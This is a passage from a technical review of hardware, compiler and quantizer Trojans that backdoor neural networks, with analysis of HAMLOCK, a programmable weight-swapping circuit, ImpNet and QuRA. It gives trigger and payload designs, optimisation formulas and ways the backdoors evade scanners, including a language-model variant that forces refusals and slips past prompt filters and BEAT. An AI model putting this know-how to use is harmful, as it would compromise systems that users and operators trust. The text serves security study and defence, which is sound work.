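The edit leaves a visible trace, a first-layer neuron whose weights are zero except in one small square. Amgain and colleagues accept that a careful defender might find it, so their alternative uses three neurons that the network can do without, in three randomly chosen layers. A neuron deep in the network never receives the patch directly, so its signal is less reliable. On CIFAR-10, one such neuron gave a success rate of only 74%. The Trojan therefore fires only if all three neurons exceed their thresholds, which rarely happens with clean images. Adding more neurons helps the attack but lowers accuracy on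 clean images. With nine, the success rate was 97.7%, but clean accuracy fell from 92.9% to 89.3%.

### What the circuits read and change

The networks in these experiments store numbers in 32-bit floating-point form. One bit gives the sign, eight give the exponent and 23 give the fraction. The exponent goes up by one each time a number doubles, so a circuit that reads only those eight bits can detect whether a value has reached a threshold such as 4 or 8.

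When the threshold is zero, the one-neuron Trojan reads only the sign bit. It has to read that bit before the network's activation function sets negative values to zero. The three-neuron Trojan reads three exponents, or 24 bits in total. For the equivalent job, a circuit that recognised a 30 by 30 colour patch by itself had to compare 21,600 bits.

A second small circuit then raises the logit of the attacker's chosen class by adding a constant to its exponent. This works only if the logit is positive. In the earlier example, the stop sign with the yellow square had logits of 1.1 for "stop", 0.5 for "right of way" and −0.4 for "speed limit" with untampered weights. Adding 4 to an exponent multiplies the number by 16, so "right of way" would rise to 8 and win, but "speed limit" would drop to −6.4. Amgain and colleagues do not discuss negative logits. They set the size of the change at 1.1 times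 the largest logit they saw on clean images. That makes more sense as an amount to add to the logit itself, and their success rates suggest that they added it that way in software.

The chip can also impose conditions that an ordinary image classifier cannot, such as a count of previous images, which the classifier doesn't remember. In one test with two patches, the Trojan fired on every image that had both and on none that had only one. Amgain and colleagues also propose sequential triggers and counters. If the Trojan had a counter, even a tester who knew the exact patch could show it to a new device and still get the right answer.

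### How well it worked

The attack succeeded on 100% of triggered images for every dataset and network with one neuron, and on 93% to 100% with three. The one-neuron column below gives a range because Amgain and colleagues tested two versions. Adapting the patch to the weights reduced accuracy less than adapting the weights to the patch.

| Images and network | Clean accuracy lost, one neuron (points) | Clean accuracy lost, three neurons (points) | Success rate, three neurons |
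|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, LeNet | 0.1–0.4 | 0.0 | 100% |
| Traffic signs, VGG-16 | 0.1–1.0 | 0.8 | 96.8% |
| Traffic signs, ResNet-18 | 0.2–0.7 | 0.2 | 97.0% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.2–1.7 | 1.8 | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.3–1.1 | 1.3 | 96.0% |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 2.3–2.6 | 2.8 | 93.0% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 1.9–2.6 | 0.8 | 97.0% |

On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, Amgain and colleagues put the largest accuracy loss at 2.6 points, but their results include one of 2.8. A customer with the original model could measure a loss of that size, although the traffic-sign network in the first section lost about as much through quantization alone.

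Without the malicious hardware, the altered models classified at most 0.6% of triggered images as the attacker's class. Adding the hardware did not change the reported accuracy on clean images, so ordinary images rarely or never activated the circuit.

The attacker needs little data. The three-neuron attack used 100 clean images to set the weights, and with five it still reached 70% on CIFAR-10.

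### Why model scanners find nothing

Wang, Yao and colleagues designed the scanner Neural Cleanse, presented in *Neural Cleanse*, to find hidden triggers in a network. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) explains that, for each class, the scanner searches for the smallest change that makes the network classify images from all the other classes as that class. This change is fairly large for every class in a clean network, but a backdoor's trigger is a shortcut, so one class in a backdoored network needs a much smaller change than the rest.

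Suppose the changes for five classes have sizes of 95, 98, 100, 103 and 20. The median is 98, and the distances from it are 3, 0, 2, 5 and 78. The median of those distances is 3. The last class's distance is 26 times that, so the scanner flags the class, and the reviewer has a good idea of what the trigger looks like.

In a HAMLOCK model, the patch pushes one neuron to a high value, but the later layers still give the right answer, so a stop sign with the patch is still classified as a stop sign. The search for a small change that turns every input into "right of way" therefore fails, because only the chip connects the patch to that label. Even if the scanner tried the exact patch, the model's output would not reveal the Trojan.

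Amgain and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse and a second scanner, MNTD, on the altered models, and neither detected any of them. Both scanners also missed every model with DFBA, a recent backdoor, included for comparison, that lies entirely in the weights. The explanation above is sound, but these two scanners would have failed against a good conventional backdoor as well, so their failure here is only limited evidence that splitting the Trojan helps it evade detection.

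Better evidence comes from IBD-PSC and TED, two detectors that examine the network's internal values or weights to decide whether an image carries a trigger. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The detectors' AUC was between 0.89 and 1 against DFBA, but between 0.47 and 0.51 against HAMLOCK. Both attacks used the same kind of simple square patch, so splitting the Trojan does seem to account for the difference here.

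The detectors would face a different task on the finished device, since the system now gives wrong answers. Amgain and colleagues tried two detectors that need only inputs and outputs, STRIP and BBCaL. With the hardware active, the detectors' scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.60. But they did little better against DFBA, where the best score was 0.63, so the experiment mainly shows that these two detectors are weak. Nobody ran Neural Cleanse on the complete system. It uses the network's internal gradients to improve its guesses, and a finished device does not provide them.

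Retraining did not remove the signal either. The one-neuron attack still worked every time after several kinds of fine-tuning and pruning, even when the defender had real examples of triggered images. Those images already receive the correct label, so retraining on them creates no pressure to change the neuron. Amgain and colleagues say the attack kept a 100% success rate throughout, but this is true only of the one-neuron version. With three neurons, the rate fell as low as 89.5%.

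### The same approach on language models

Later work on language models shows that a stronger trigger signal can make the attack easier to detect. In a November 2026 follow-up to HAMLOCK, Amgain and colleagues first tried the single-neuron method with a trigger word in place of a patch. A word can appear anywhere in a prompt, and its effect on a neuron varies with the words around it, so the attacker needs a wider gap between the neuron's clean and triggered values. With no added gap, the circuit recognized 78.9% of triggered prompts, and WeightWatch, a detector that checks for changes in a model's weights, flagged 4.5% of them. The widest gap raised the circuit's rate to 98.3% but also raised WeightWatch's to 87.5%.

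One version of the Trojan avoids this problem by triggering on comparisons between values instead of on high values. The circuit checks up to eight pairs of intermediate values and fires only if the chosen value is the larger one in every pair, so no single value has to be unusual. WeightWatch did no better than guessing against this version.

The payload is also split between the chip and the model. An attack on a classifier only has to force one class to win, but an attack on a language model has to shape a whole reply. The chip therefore overwrites a handful of intermediate values, once, with a pattern that never occurs in normal use, and edited weights in the model respond to that pattern by producing the kind of reply the attacker wants. The attack made a modified Qwen model with 3 billion parameters refuse 99.9% of harmless requests that contained the trigger. Without the hardware Trojan,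 the modified model refused 3.3%, about the same as the original model.

Another version of the Trojan activates only when the model itself writes the trigger word. The chip can tell when this happens because it reads the prompt and writes the reply in separate phases. A filter that checks users' prompts for suspicious words would not detect the trigger.

Testing the active system worked better here than with images. BEAT, a detector, sends the model a harmful request together with the user's prompt and checks whether the model refuses as usual. It caught 93% to 97% of triggered prompts when the payload started with the first word of the reply, and wrongly flagged 5% of clean ones. When the payload was delayed by 32 tokens (words or parts of words), BEAT caught only 5% to 12%, so an attacker who knew which part of the reply it checks could usually evade it.

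The hardware also affected prompts without the trigger. The Qwen model refused 5.1% of harmless ones when the Trojan was present, up from 1.7% without it. A customer who ran a few hundred ordinary prompts on both the device and a trusted computer would have a fair chance of noticing the difference.

### How small the circuit is

Amgain and colleagues report the area of the HAMLOCK circuit as a percentage of each of three accelerators. The one-neuron circuit takes up 71.3 square micrometres and the three-neuron circuit about 100, regardless of the network, so the percentages below depend almost entirely on the accelerator's area.

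| Accelerator for | Area (µm²) | Added area, one / three neurons | Power (mW) | Added power, one / three neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 95,044 | 0.08% / 0.10% | 0.70 | 1.14% / 3.39% |
| LeNet | 157,554 | 0.05% / 0.06% | 51.6 | 0.02% / 0.05% |
| ResNet-18 | 2,840,087 | 0.003% / 0.004% | 186.7 | 0.004% / 0.013% |

VGG-16 is by far the largest of these networks but has the smallest accelerator, because that design reuses the same few arithmetic units. The worst figure for added power, 3.39%, is high because the accelerator is so small; the Trojan circuit draws only 0.024 milliwatts.

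The VGG-16 figure also cannot include memory for the weights. An area of 95,044 square micrometres divided among the network's 14.7 million convolutional weights would leave about 0.006 square micrometres for each, far too little to store 32 bits. A complete chip would be much larger, so the Trojan's share of it would be smaller than the table suggests, which favours the attacker.

On the other hand, the circuit may be incomplete. The simplified version that Amgain and colleagues publish compares the three exponents at the same moment, but most accelerators compute one layer after another. A working Trojan would have to store each result and detect when the right neuron's value was passing through. Each neuron can have a fixed place in an accelerator built for one network, but in a general-purpose one the same unit computes thousands of neurons in turn, so the attacker would also have to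 control the compiler and make it send the altered neurons to the infected units. Amgain and colleagues assume the attacker can do this but do not demonstrate it.

### Is it really undetectable?

Amgain and colleagues call the hardware Trojan undetectable in their abstract, but they ran no hardware detection tests. They argue that a tester would never hit the right internal state by chance, and that normal variation between chips would hide the extra area and power. Both arguments are reasonable against someone who measures a whole chip from outside. They are much weaker against a reviewer with the design files, because a comparator wired from one neuron to one output is equally odd in a design of any size. Co-author Swarup Bhunia was more cautious than the abstract when he told Help Net Security that "an effective defense can be built" by checking manufactured chips and monitoring models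 as they run.

Nobody has manufactured the circuit either. Amgain and colleagues used commercial software to convert it into gates for a 45-nanometre process and estimate its area and power. They measured the success rates separately, in software. *FINN-Tro* did run its counter-based Trojan on a real FPGA board, at close to the normal speed, but left input-dependent triggers for future work.

In the language-model follow-up, Amgain and colleagues went further by adding the Trojan to a working open-source accelerator design. They simulated the circuit's logic, but the design is for a toy model with 260,000 parameters, while the models in the attack experiments had at least 1.5 billion. They report that the Trojan added four LUTs to a design with 232,998.

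Four LUTs cannot be the Trojan's real size. Comparing two 32-bit numbers means reading 64 bits, and four LUTs with six inputs each can read at most 24. The reported share of the chip's LUTs in use also rises from 25.78% to 25.82%, an increase that would be about 360 LUTs. Either the design software saved space elsewhere or one of the figures is wrong. The Trojan is small in any case, since even 360 LUTs would be only about 0.15% of the design.

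Their argument about detection tools has a similar problem. Some tools look for signals that rarely change, since triggers tend to behave that way. Amgain and colleagues reply that each of their comparisons looks normal because it is true for about half of all inputs. But the signal that combines the comparisons has to stay off nearly all the time, or the Trojan would fire constantly. In their simulation, the payload never activated in 50,000 to 100,000 random inputs. They present this as evidence of stealth, but these tools look for signals that never change.

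Another gap in the evidence is that Amgain and colleagues did not test HAMLOCK with 8-bit integers, which many embedded accelerators use, so its success rate on those chips is unknown. HAMLOCK reads the sign or exponent of 32-bit floating-point values, and integers have no exponent. The approach should still carry over, because signed integers have a sign bit and the language-model Trojan compares 32-bit integers that represent fractions, without using exponents. But quantization could make the trigger harder to detect. If the accelerator caps values at 127, a triggered value and a high clean value may both become 127, and the circuit would have to read the wider running total instead.

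The attack's dependence on one model is harder to overcome. The circuit has to monitor the right neurons, use the right thresholds and raise the right output, and in the version that Amgain and colleagues tested, the size of the payload is also fixed in hardware. If the owner later installs a clean, newly trained network, the chip keeps monitoring neurons that no longer respond to the patch. The researchers mention that storing the payload's value in a small register could let the attacker change it later, but they did not use one in their experiments.

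## Can a Trojan be built into a chip before the model exists?

An attacker can build a Trojan into a chip before anyone has trained the network, as long as the circuit only has to replace some weights and somebody supplies the new ones later. Warnecke and colleagues (ACSAC 2024) built such a circuit into the Xilinx accelerator. It holds nothing malicious until somebody programs it. After that, it replaces a few of the traffic-sign network's weights each time the load unit brings them onto the chip, and the network usually classifies a stop sign with a patch on it as a right-of-way sign.

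HAMLOCK's attacker needs the model while altering the hardware, but Amgain and colleagues assume the attacker has no access to the device after delivery. In their language-model follow-up, they note that a supplier can adjust the Trojan to each customer's model during integration, though the supplier still needs that model before delivering the accelerator. The programmable Trojan removes this requirement, but someone must have access to the finished device.

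### What access each stage requires

To insert the Trojan, an attacker must be able to change the accelerator's design files or netlist. Several suppliers can do this, as can someone who intercepts the files in transit between companies. The added circuit compares the external-memory address in each load instruction with a stored list. When an address matches, the circuit replaces the incoming weights with weights from its own small memory. The circuit does not depend on a particular network. The attacker must also leave a way to write to the small memory after the chip is in use.

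Choosing the replacement weights requires a copy of the deployed network. Warnecke and colleagues suggest that an attacker could extract it from a car during a routine inspection, break into the car, gain remote access, or infiltrate the company that deploys the network. The attacker doesn't need the training data. The researchers instead used 30 photographs of stop signs they took in their own city.

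A second Trojan could leak the network's weights to an attacker within Wi-Fi range, without anyone touching the car. *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues, 2025) describes this circuit, which hides a byte of the weights in the opening signal of every Wi-Fi frame the device sends. The circuit copies whatever weights the device holds, so it too can be built into the chip before the model exists. In the experiments, the largest of the four networks leaked within two hours over a fast, stable connection.

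That result is less useful against the Xilinx accelerator. Barbaza and colleagues left the accelerator out of their prototype because the board was too small, and supplied the weights from outside. They also assume that the weights sit in on-chip memory, but the Xilinx accelerator holds only a piece of the network at a time, so the circuit would have to capture each piece as it passed through. At one byte per frame, the convolutional weights of VGG-16 alone would take 14.7 million frames. The attacker must also already know how the network's layers fit together.

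To load the backdoor, the attacker needs access to the car again, through a workshop or an over-the-air update. The attacker converts the new weights to the accelerator's number format, finds where the original weights are stored in external memory, and writes the new values and those addresses into the Trojan. The attacker can put the dormant circuit in every car of a model line but program only a few of them. A tester who receives an unprogrammed car will then find no malicious behaviour.

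A patch on a road sign is enough to trigger the backdoor. The car still runs the original model file, so a cryptographic check of the file passes.

### Finding the smallest backdoor

The Trojan's memory has to be small to stay inconspicuous, so the attacker wants to change as few weights as possible. Warnecke and colleagues state this as an optimisation problem. Let θ be the network's original weights and δ the list of changes to them, most of which should be zero. Let F be a set of photographs of stop signs and T the patch. The attacker wants to

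minimise ‖δ‖₀, so that for every photograph x in F

f(x; θ + δ) = "stop" and f(x + T; θ + δ) = "right of way".

Here f is the network's answer, and ‖δ‖₀ is the number of nonzero entries in δ. The two conditions require the network to answer normally without the patch and to give the attacker's answer with it. They cover only stop signs. The researchers measured accuracy on the other classes afterwards.

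Nobody can try every combination of weights in a large network, so they solved an easier problem. They adjusted δ in small steps, as in ordinary training, to reduce the sum

Σ [ℓ(f(x; θ + δ), "stop") + ℓ(f(x + T; θ + δ), "right of way")] + λ‖δ‖ₚ,

where ℓ measures how far the network is from giving the stated answer. The last term is a penalty on the changes, and λ sets its strength. A stronger penalty gives a smaller backdoor, but it also limits how often the backdoor works.

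They changed only the last layer. They designed the patch to drive one of that layer's inputs to a very high value, because a single weight on a strong input can affect the output as much as many weights on weaker inputs. To choose the input, they placed the patch on an empty image and measured how strongly its pixels affected each candidate. An earlier method by Liu and colleagues chose the candidate with the largest weights attached to it, regardless of the patch.

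The three-class layer from the first section shows why a stronger input needs a smaller weight change. With the yellow square on the sign, the third input was 20, and "stop" led "right of way" by 1,100 to 500. Raising the "right of way" weight on that input by 31, from 15 to 46, adds 620, just enough to reverse the order. If a larger square drove the input to 40, the lead would be 1,700 to 800, and an increase of 23 would be enough. On a plain stop sign the input is 1, so either change adds at most 31 to the "right of way" total, which is 315 behind.

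After the optimisation, the researchers applied the changes one at a time, largest first, until 90% of images with the patch received the wrong answer. They discarded the remaining changes.

### Three ways to penalise changes

The result depends heavily on p, which determines what the penalty measures. L0 (p = 0) counts the changed weights, regardless of how large the changes are. L1 adds up the sizes of the changes. L2 takes the square root of the sum of their squares.

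In the example, the attacker could raise one weight by 31, or get the same effect by raising the "right of way" weight by 15 and lowering the "stop" weight on the same input by 16. The L0 norm is 1 for the single change and 2 for the pair, so an attacker minimising L0 would choose the single change. The L1 norm is 31 for both. The L2 norm is 31 for the single change and about 22 for the pair, so an attacker minimising L2 would spread the change out.

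L1 still produces few changes in a real layer because the layer's inputs differ in strength. The second input in the example is only 4, so a change there has to be five times as large to have the same effect, and its L1 penalty is also five times as large. L2 penalizes small changes very little, so it produces some on weak inputs too.

The table gives the number of changed weights in VGG-16 for a 90% success rate. Quantization altered the count only for L0.

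| Patch (share of image) | Liu and colleagues' method | L0, before → after quantization | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 20 pixels (1%) | 1,339 | 139 → 43,739 | 617 | 813 |
| 30 × 30 pixels (2.25%) | 1,092 | 13 → 43,739 | 80 | 202 |
| 40 × 40 pixels (4%) | 87 | 3 → 43,739 | 63 | 74 |
| 50 × 50 pixels (6.25%) | 60 | 2 → 43,739 | 7 | 12 |

Larger patches make the attacker's work in the chip much easier, but they are easier to see on a road sign. The 50-pixel patch is a quarter as wide as the image.

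L0 looks best before quantization. With a 30-pixel patch, it needs to change only 13 weights, while L1 needs to change 80. After quantization, L1 still needs 80 changes, but L0 needs 43,739, which is over 99% of the weights in the last layer. The Trojan would then have to store nearly 44 kilobytes of replacement weights.

### How one large weight changes all the others

L0 counts only how many weights change, so the optimisation can make a few weights very large, and one large weight can make the quantization step larger for all the others. According to MQBench's *Vitis*, part of the documentation for a quantization benchmark, Xilinx's toolchain uses one step size for each block of weights, and that step must be a power of two.

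Suppose a layer has the five weights below and a step of 1/128. An 8-bit integer can then represent values up to 127/128, or about 0.99. The table compares two backdoors that each change the weights by 1.4 in total.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | −0.9 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Stored integers | −115 | −38 | 26 | 64 | 90 |
| One large change | −0.9 | −0.3 | **1.6** | 0.5 | 0.7 |
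| Stored integers, step 1/64 | −58 | −19 | 102 | 32 | 45 |
| Two smaller changes | −0.9 | **0.4** | **0.9** | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Stored integers, step 1/128 | −115 | 51 | 115 | 64 | 90 |

The weight of 1.6 does not fit the old range, so the step doubles and all five integers change. Four of them still represent roughly the same weights, but the Trojan swaps stored integers, so it would have to replace all five. The two smaller changes fit the old range and alter only two integers.

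A power-of-two step may also explain why L0 ended at exactly 43,739 with every patch size. If the step grew by the same factor each time, the same integers would change whether the attacker altered 139 weights or two. L1 also produced some unusually large weights, but evidently none large enough to change the step.

Large weights cause problems in ordinary models too. *Model Quantization*, the current documentation from Xilinx's owner AMD, describes object detectors whose output combines box coordinates of up to 640 with confidence scores between 0 and 1. Using one quantization step size for both distorts the scores so much that the detector misses objects.

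A quantizer can cut a large weight down to the limit of its range instead of widening the range to fit it. *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (2021) explains that this makes the large weight less accurate but avoids coarser rounding of the others. *Low-bit Model Quantization for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes one method that ignores the top and bottom 1% of values when setting the range. The default method in AMD's *Full List of Quantization Configuration Features* instead chooses the step with the smallest total squared error.

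For a layer of 44,032 weights between −1 and 1, doubling the step adds about 0.67 to the total squared error, if the rounding errors are evenly spread. The quantizer would therefore clip a weight of 1.5 to 0.99, which adds only 0.26, but would double the step for a weight of 2, because clipping it would add 1.02. Both outcomes hinder the attacker, since clipping the weight weakens the backdoor and widening the range increases the number of replacements.

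Warnecke and colleagues found the same pattern in other networks. On AlexNet, VGG-13 and VGG-19, L0 needed 7 to 19 changes before quantization and about 175,000 after it, while L1 needed 499 to 654 both times. The most extreme case was a face-recognition network with 2,622 people, where L0 went from four changes to 10.6 million. L1 needed five both times and lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. The backdoor in this network makes it mistake one enrolled person for another when the patch is present, which is easier than getting it to accept a stranger.

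### The test on a real accelerator

Warnecke and colleagues tested the Trojan in hardware by putting it into the Xilinx accelerator on an FPGA board and running VGG-16 with an L1 backdoor and the 50-pixel patch. Before quantization, replacing seven weights had been enough for 90% success. Seven replacements worked less well on the accelerator, although quantization had not increased the number of weights to replace. The unchanged counts in the earlier table therefore show how much the Trojan has to store, but not how well the backdoor works after quantization.

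The researchers tested up to 100 replacements. With 30, which they considered a good compromise, the success rate was 78.15%. The rate levelled off near 83% after about 40, so using more memory for further replacements would have gained the attacker almost nothing.

Accuracy on clean images stayed around 94%, about the same as for the quantized network without the backdoor. The Trojan made the circuit 0.24% larger, which is about 90 LUTs if the percentage refers to LUT count. It added no clock cycles, so inference took no longer.

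The paper's abstract describes the backdoor as working "reliably", which somewhat overstates a success rate of 78%. More than one in five stop signs with the patch were still classified correctly. As with HAMLOCK, the tests used patches added to image files, so the success rate with a physical sticker is unknown.

The backdoor replaces 30 weights, less than 0.0003% of the whole network. The higher figure in the abstract, 0.069%, is their share of the last layer only.

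To change those 30 weights, the Trojan replaces whole 16-byte memory lines, because that takes less logic than replacing single bytes. It fills the rest of each line with copies of the original weights. Even if every changed weight were in a different line, the replacements would take up only 480 bytes.

Later research suggests that 30 is far from the minimum. Researchers who attack networks with Rowhammer also need small backdoors, because they have to flip each of the backdoor's bits in a running device's memory. *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists two early designs that needed 84 and 12 flips on ResNet-20. In *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) needed only one flip on networks with 32-bit floating-point weights and reported an average success rate of 99.6%. They chose the weight first and then designed a trigger to suit it. *Backdoor Attacks on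 Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (ICCV 2025) did the same with one flip on quantized networks and reported 98.9%.

A programmable Trojan can replace a weight with any value of the same size, including the value a bit flip would produce, so a one-flip backdoor would need only one replacement line. An attacker who edits a network after quantization also avoids the range problem, because the step size is already fixed. Nobody appears to have combined a programmable Trojan with a one-flip backdoor on an accelerator, and the single-flip triggers might not work when captured by a camera.

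Like HAMLOCK, the Trojan would be more dependable than Rowhammer. Roy and colleagues note that only about 0.05% of memory cells are vulnerable to Rowhammer and that these cells differ from chip to chip, so a backdoor that works on one device may fail on another. Their method adapts the backdoor to each memory chip and reached nearly 90% success on three chips, with accuracy above 83% on clean images.

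### How realistic is it?

Warnecke and colleagues admit that their attacker needs "significant capabilities", and think nation-states and multinational corporations have them. The attacker has to tamper with the chip's design and later reach both the deployed network and the device. Someone with that much access to a car, for example, could often replace the model file instead. The Trojan is worth the trouble mainly when the owner checks the file, or when the attacker wants an investigator to find a clean file after an accident.

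The attacker also has to work out the order of the weights in memory, as the researchers did, and that order has to stay the same because the circuit they built identifies its target only by address. If a software update or deliberate reordering moved the weights, the Trojan would miss them. In the researchers' outline of the attack, the Trojan stays dormant for every network except its target, but a different network with weights at the same addresses would receive the replacements too.

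The biggest gap in the evidence concerns ASICs. Warnecke and colleagues' design calls for an interface for the attacker to program the Trojan after delivery, but they never built it. On the FPGA, they loaded the replacement weights by updating the bitstream instead. An attacker who can replace the bitstream has little need for a dormant Trojan, because the new bitstream could contain the whole circuit. The dormant design is most useful on an ASIC, which has no bitstream to replace.

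Warnecke and colleagues argue that the attack "carries easily over" to ASICs such as Google's TPU. The swapping circuit probably would, since it is ordinary logic in a part that most accelerators have. But an ASIC version would also need writable memory and a path for loading data into it from outside. The 0.24% figure does not include that path, and a reviewer with the design files could look for it. Without a golden reference, though, the reviewer would have to recognise the path as unwanted in an unfamiliar design.

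### What happens when the owner updates the model

A carmaker may retrain the network with new photographs after the attacker has programmed the Trojan. Warnecke and colleagues tested this by training AlexNet, VGG-13 and VGG-19 for 20 more rounds on about 4,400 images and inserting the backdoor after each round. The backdoor's success rate started at about 90%. After 20 rounds, the average was still between 88% and 92% for eleven of the twelve combinations of network and method. It was 79% for the other, apparently L1 on AlexNet.

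Modest retraining therefore does not remove the backdoor, because the Trojan puts the attacker's weights back each time the network runs, however much the owner's training has changed the originals. The backdoor fails only if the rest of the network changes so much that the patch no longer produces a strong signal at the right input.

The researchers ran this test on the networks, not on the accelerator. On the accelerator, quantization adds another risk for the attacker. If retraining changed the layer's step size, the Trojan would still supply the old integers, but they would represent different weights. In the five-weight example, a replacement of 115 represents about 0.9 with a step of 1/128 and about 1.8 with a step of 1/64.

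An entirely new network is a bigger problem for the attacker. If its weights lay at the same addresses, the Trojan would overwrite up to 480 of them with values from the old network, or about 1% of a last layer of the same size. The backdoor would probably stop working, and accuracy might drop enough for the owner to notice. The attacker could then extract the new network and reprogram the chip, which HAMLOCK's fixed circuit doesn't allow, but would need access to the car again.

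## How can the deployment toolchain add a backdoor?

A malicious deployment toolchain can add a backdoor to every new network, because the owner has to convert each one with it before the chip can run it. With the programmable Trojan of Warnecke and colleagues, the attacker needs access again whenever the owner installs an entirely new network. The toolchain works on the complete model, and conversion is supposed to change the file, so a buyer can't reject the converted file just because it differs from the original.

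The supplier of a model can prepare the weights so that an uncompromised toolchain turns the harmless-looking model into a backdoored one. If the toolchain also generates the accelerator, a malicious version of it can put the Trojan in the circuit without changing the model.

| What the attacker controls | The model file before conversion | Where the backdoor appears |
|---|---|---|
| The compiler or quantizer | Clean | In the converted model |
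| Only the model | Altered, but gives normal answers even with the trigger | In the converted model, or only on some machines |
| The accelerator generator | Clean | In the circuit |

### A compiler that adds a trigger check

In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) altered TVM, a widely used compiler for neural networks, so that it adds an extra branch to the network it compiles. The branch looks for a pattern in the input and sets a value t to 1 if the pattern is there and 0 if it is not. The compiled program then outputs

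(1 − t)·y + t·y*,

where y is the network's own answer and y* is the attacker's. Clifford and colleagues report a 100% success rate and no loss of accuracy, on both images and text. Both results follow almost directly from the formula, as long as the pattern never turns up by accident.

Retraining the network does not remove the backdoor, because the backdoor does not depend on the weights and the compiler adds the branch again when the owner recompiles. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) groups ImpNet with other attacks that add malicious operations to a network's structure. It cites an experiment in which one such backdoor still worked 96.2% of the time after researchers had reset all the weights and retrained the network on clean data, while the success rate of a conventional backdoor in the weights fell below 2%.

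Clifford and colleagues describe three ways a backdoor added by a compiler could reach users. A user might download a model someone else has compiled, or install a prebuilt compiler without checking its source. An attacker might also submit backdoored code to an honest compiler project, for example as part of support for a new chip. This last route matters for embedded accelerators because each new design needs its own code in the compiler.

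### Why random testing will not find the image trigger

The trigger is a pattern of repeated values. In the pattern 1 0 0 1 1, for example, each 1 stands for the same value A, and each 0 stands for any value other than A. The pixel values 90, 91, 91, 90, 90 match this pattern with A = 90, and 40, 41, 39, 40, 40 match it with A = 40. The attacker can therefore use the same trigger in a bright or dark part of a picture.

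For images, Clifford and colleagues used a 10-by-10-pixel square in a low-contrast area as the trigger. They set each colour value to the area's average or one step away from it, a change too small to see. The extra branch looks for the square at every position. A hardware Trojan would need a lot of circuitry for this search, but a compiled program needs only one more function, which had a negligible effect on running time.

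They measure how hard a trigger is to guess by its entropy, the number of yes-or-no guesses that somebody who already knows the style of trigger would have to get right. Each of the three colour values in each pixel is either equal to A or not, so

entropy = 10 × 10 × 3 = 300 bits.

That allows 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 46,225 places for a square of this size. A tester who put a different pattern in each place and ran a billion images a second would need about 10⁵⁹ times the age of the universe to try them all. Ordinary photographs are no more likely to match by accident. A patch of overexposed cloud would trigger a simple matcher for white squares, but it doesn't match here because all its values are the same.

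The text trigger is much weaker. It consists of the gaps between successive uses of one word, such as "and". With seven gaps of one to nine words each, the entropy is

log₂(9⁷) ≈ 22 bits,

or 4,782,969 patterns. Clifford and colleagues searched Wikipedia for their pattern and found no match, so a tester using ordinary text would miss it too. But a tester who knew the style and the range of gaps could try every pattern in about 80 minutes at a thousand texts a second. The paper calls its triggers undetectable from outside, which is fair for the images but not for the text.

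The image trigger is also fragile, because it depends on exact pixel values. Clifford and colleagues accept that JPEG compression or a little noise could disable it, and suggest that an attacker could add redundancy. As it stands, the trigger would not survive being printed on a sticker and photographed by a car's camera, so it suits an attacker who can send image files straight to the device.

### What the compiler leaves behind

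The original model and its weights are untouched, so the only trace is in the compiled program. Clifford and colleagues compiled a language model for an ordinary processor and then decompiled the machine code. The top level of the program looked the same as in a clean version, but one function further down called three extra functions, which added about 600 lines to its 12,000. The whole program had tens of thousands of lines.

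In that program, the names of the extra functions hinted at their purpose, and one contained the words "sliding window". An attacker who supplies a compiled model can remove such names, and 114 functions in the same program had already lost theirs without deliberate removal. Clifford and colleagues conclude that a reviewer could find the backdoor with prior knowledge of the attack but not in general.

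They did not test the attack on an accelerator. A design such as Xilinx's DPU has instructions for network layers rather than arbitrary programs, so a malicious compiler would have to put the trigger check on the device's main processor or build it from layer operations. The first option would leave an odd extra task on the processor, and it is unknown whether the second would work.

The idea of a compiler that adds a backdoor is much older than neural-network compilers. In 1984 Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described a compiler that inserted a backdoor whenever it compiled the Unix login program. When it compiled its own source code, it also copied the malicious parts into the new compiler. Thompson could then delete those parts from the source. Anyone who read the source of the login program or the compiler would find nothing wrong, yet every new copy of both would be malicious.

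ImpNet's compiler adds a backdoor to the models it compiles but, unlike Thompson's, does not copy the attack into later versions of itself. Clifford and colleagues changed TVM's source code, where a careful reader could find the change. Thompson's conclusion still applies to a buyer who receives TVM, or a proprietary compiler, as a compiled program, because clean source code does not prove that the program built from it is clean.

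### A quantizer that rounds the wrong way

A malicious quantizer can add a backdoor without adding any operations. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization*, call their version QuRA. A quantizer with step size s stores a weight w as

⌊w/s⌋ + r,

where r is 0 to round down and 1 to round up. An honest quantizer usually picks whichever is nearer, so it stores a weight of 23.4 steps as 23. QuRA sometimes stores it as 24, if that helps the backdoor.

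Rounding one weight the wrong way has very little effect. In the three-class example from the first section, the yellow square sets the third input to 20, so the change adds at most 20 to the "right of way" total, which is 600 behind "stop". But a real network has millions of weights, and QuRA chooses the rounding so that the trigger's effect grows from layer to layer. On VGG-16, it reached a 100% success rate with a 0.8% loss of accuracy.

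The attacker does not need to see the model or the data. Users normally give a quantizer a small set of sample inputs, called calibration data, to measure the range of values inside the network. During quantization, QuRA's code adds the trigger to copies of these samples and uses the copies to choose which weights to round up or down.

Eight-bit accelerators are harder to attack than four-bit ones because, over the same range, a four-bit step is 17 times as large as an eight-bit step, so each wrong rounding changes a four-bit weight more. In a first experiment by Chen, Zhang and colleagues on ResNet-18, a white square in the corner of the image lowered accuracy a lot at four bits but much less at eight.

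Anyone with the original weights and the step size can recompute the nearest integers and see which weights the tool rounded the other way. Such weights would be suspicious but wouldn't prove tampering, because some legitimate quantizers also round some weights the other way to improve accuracy.

### An honest quantizer can wake a dormant backdoor

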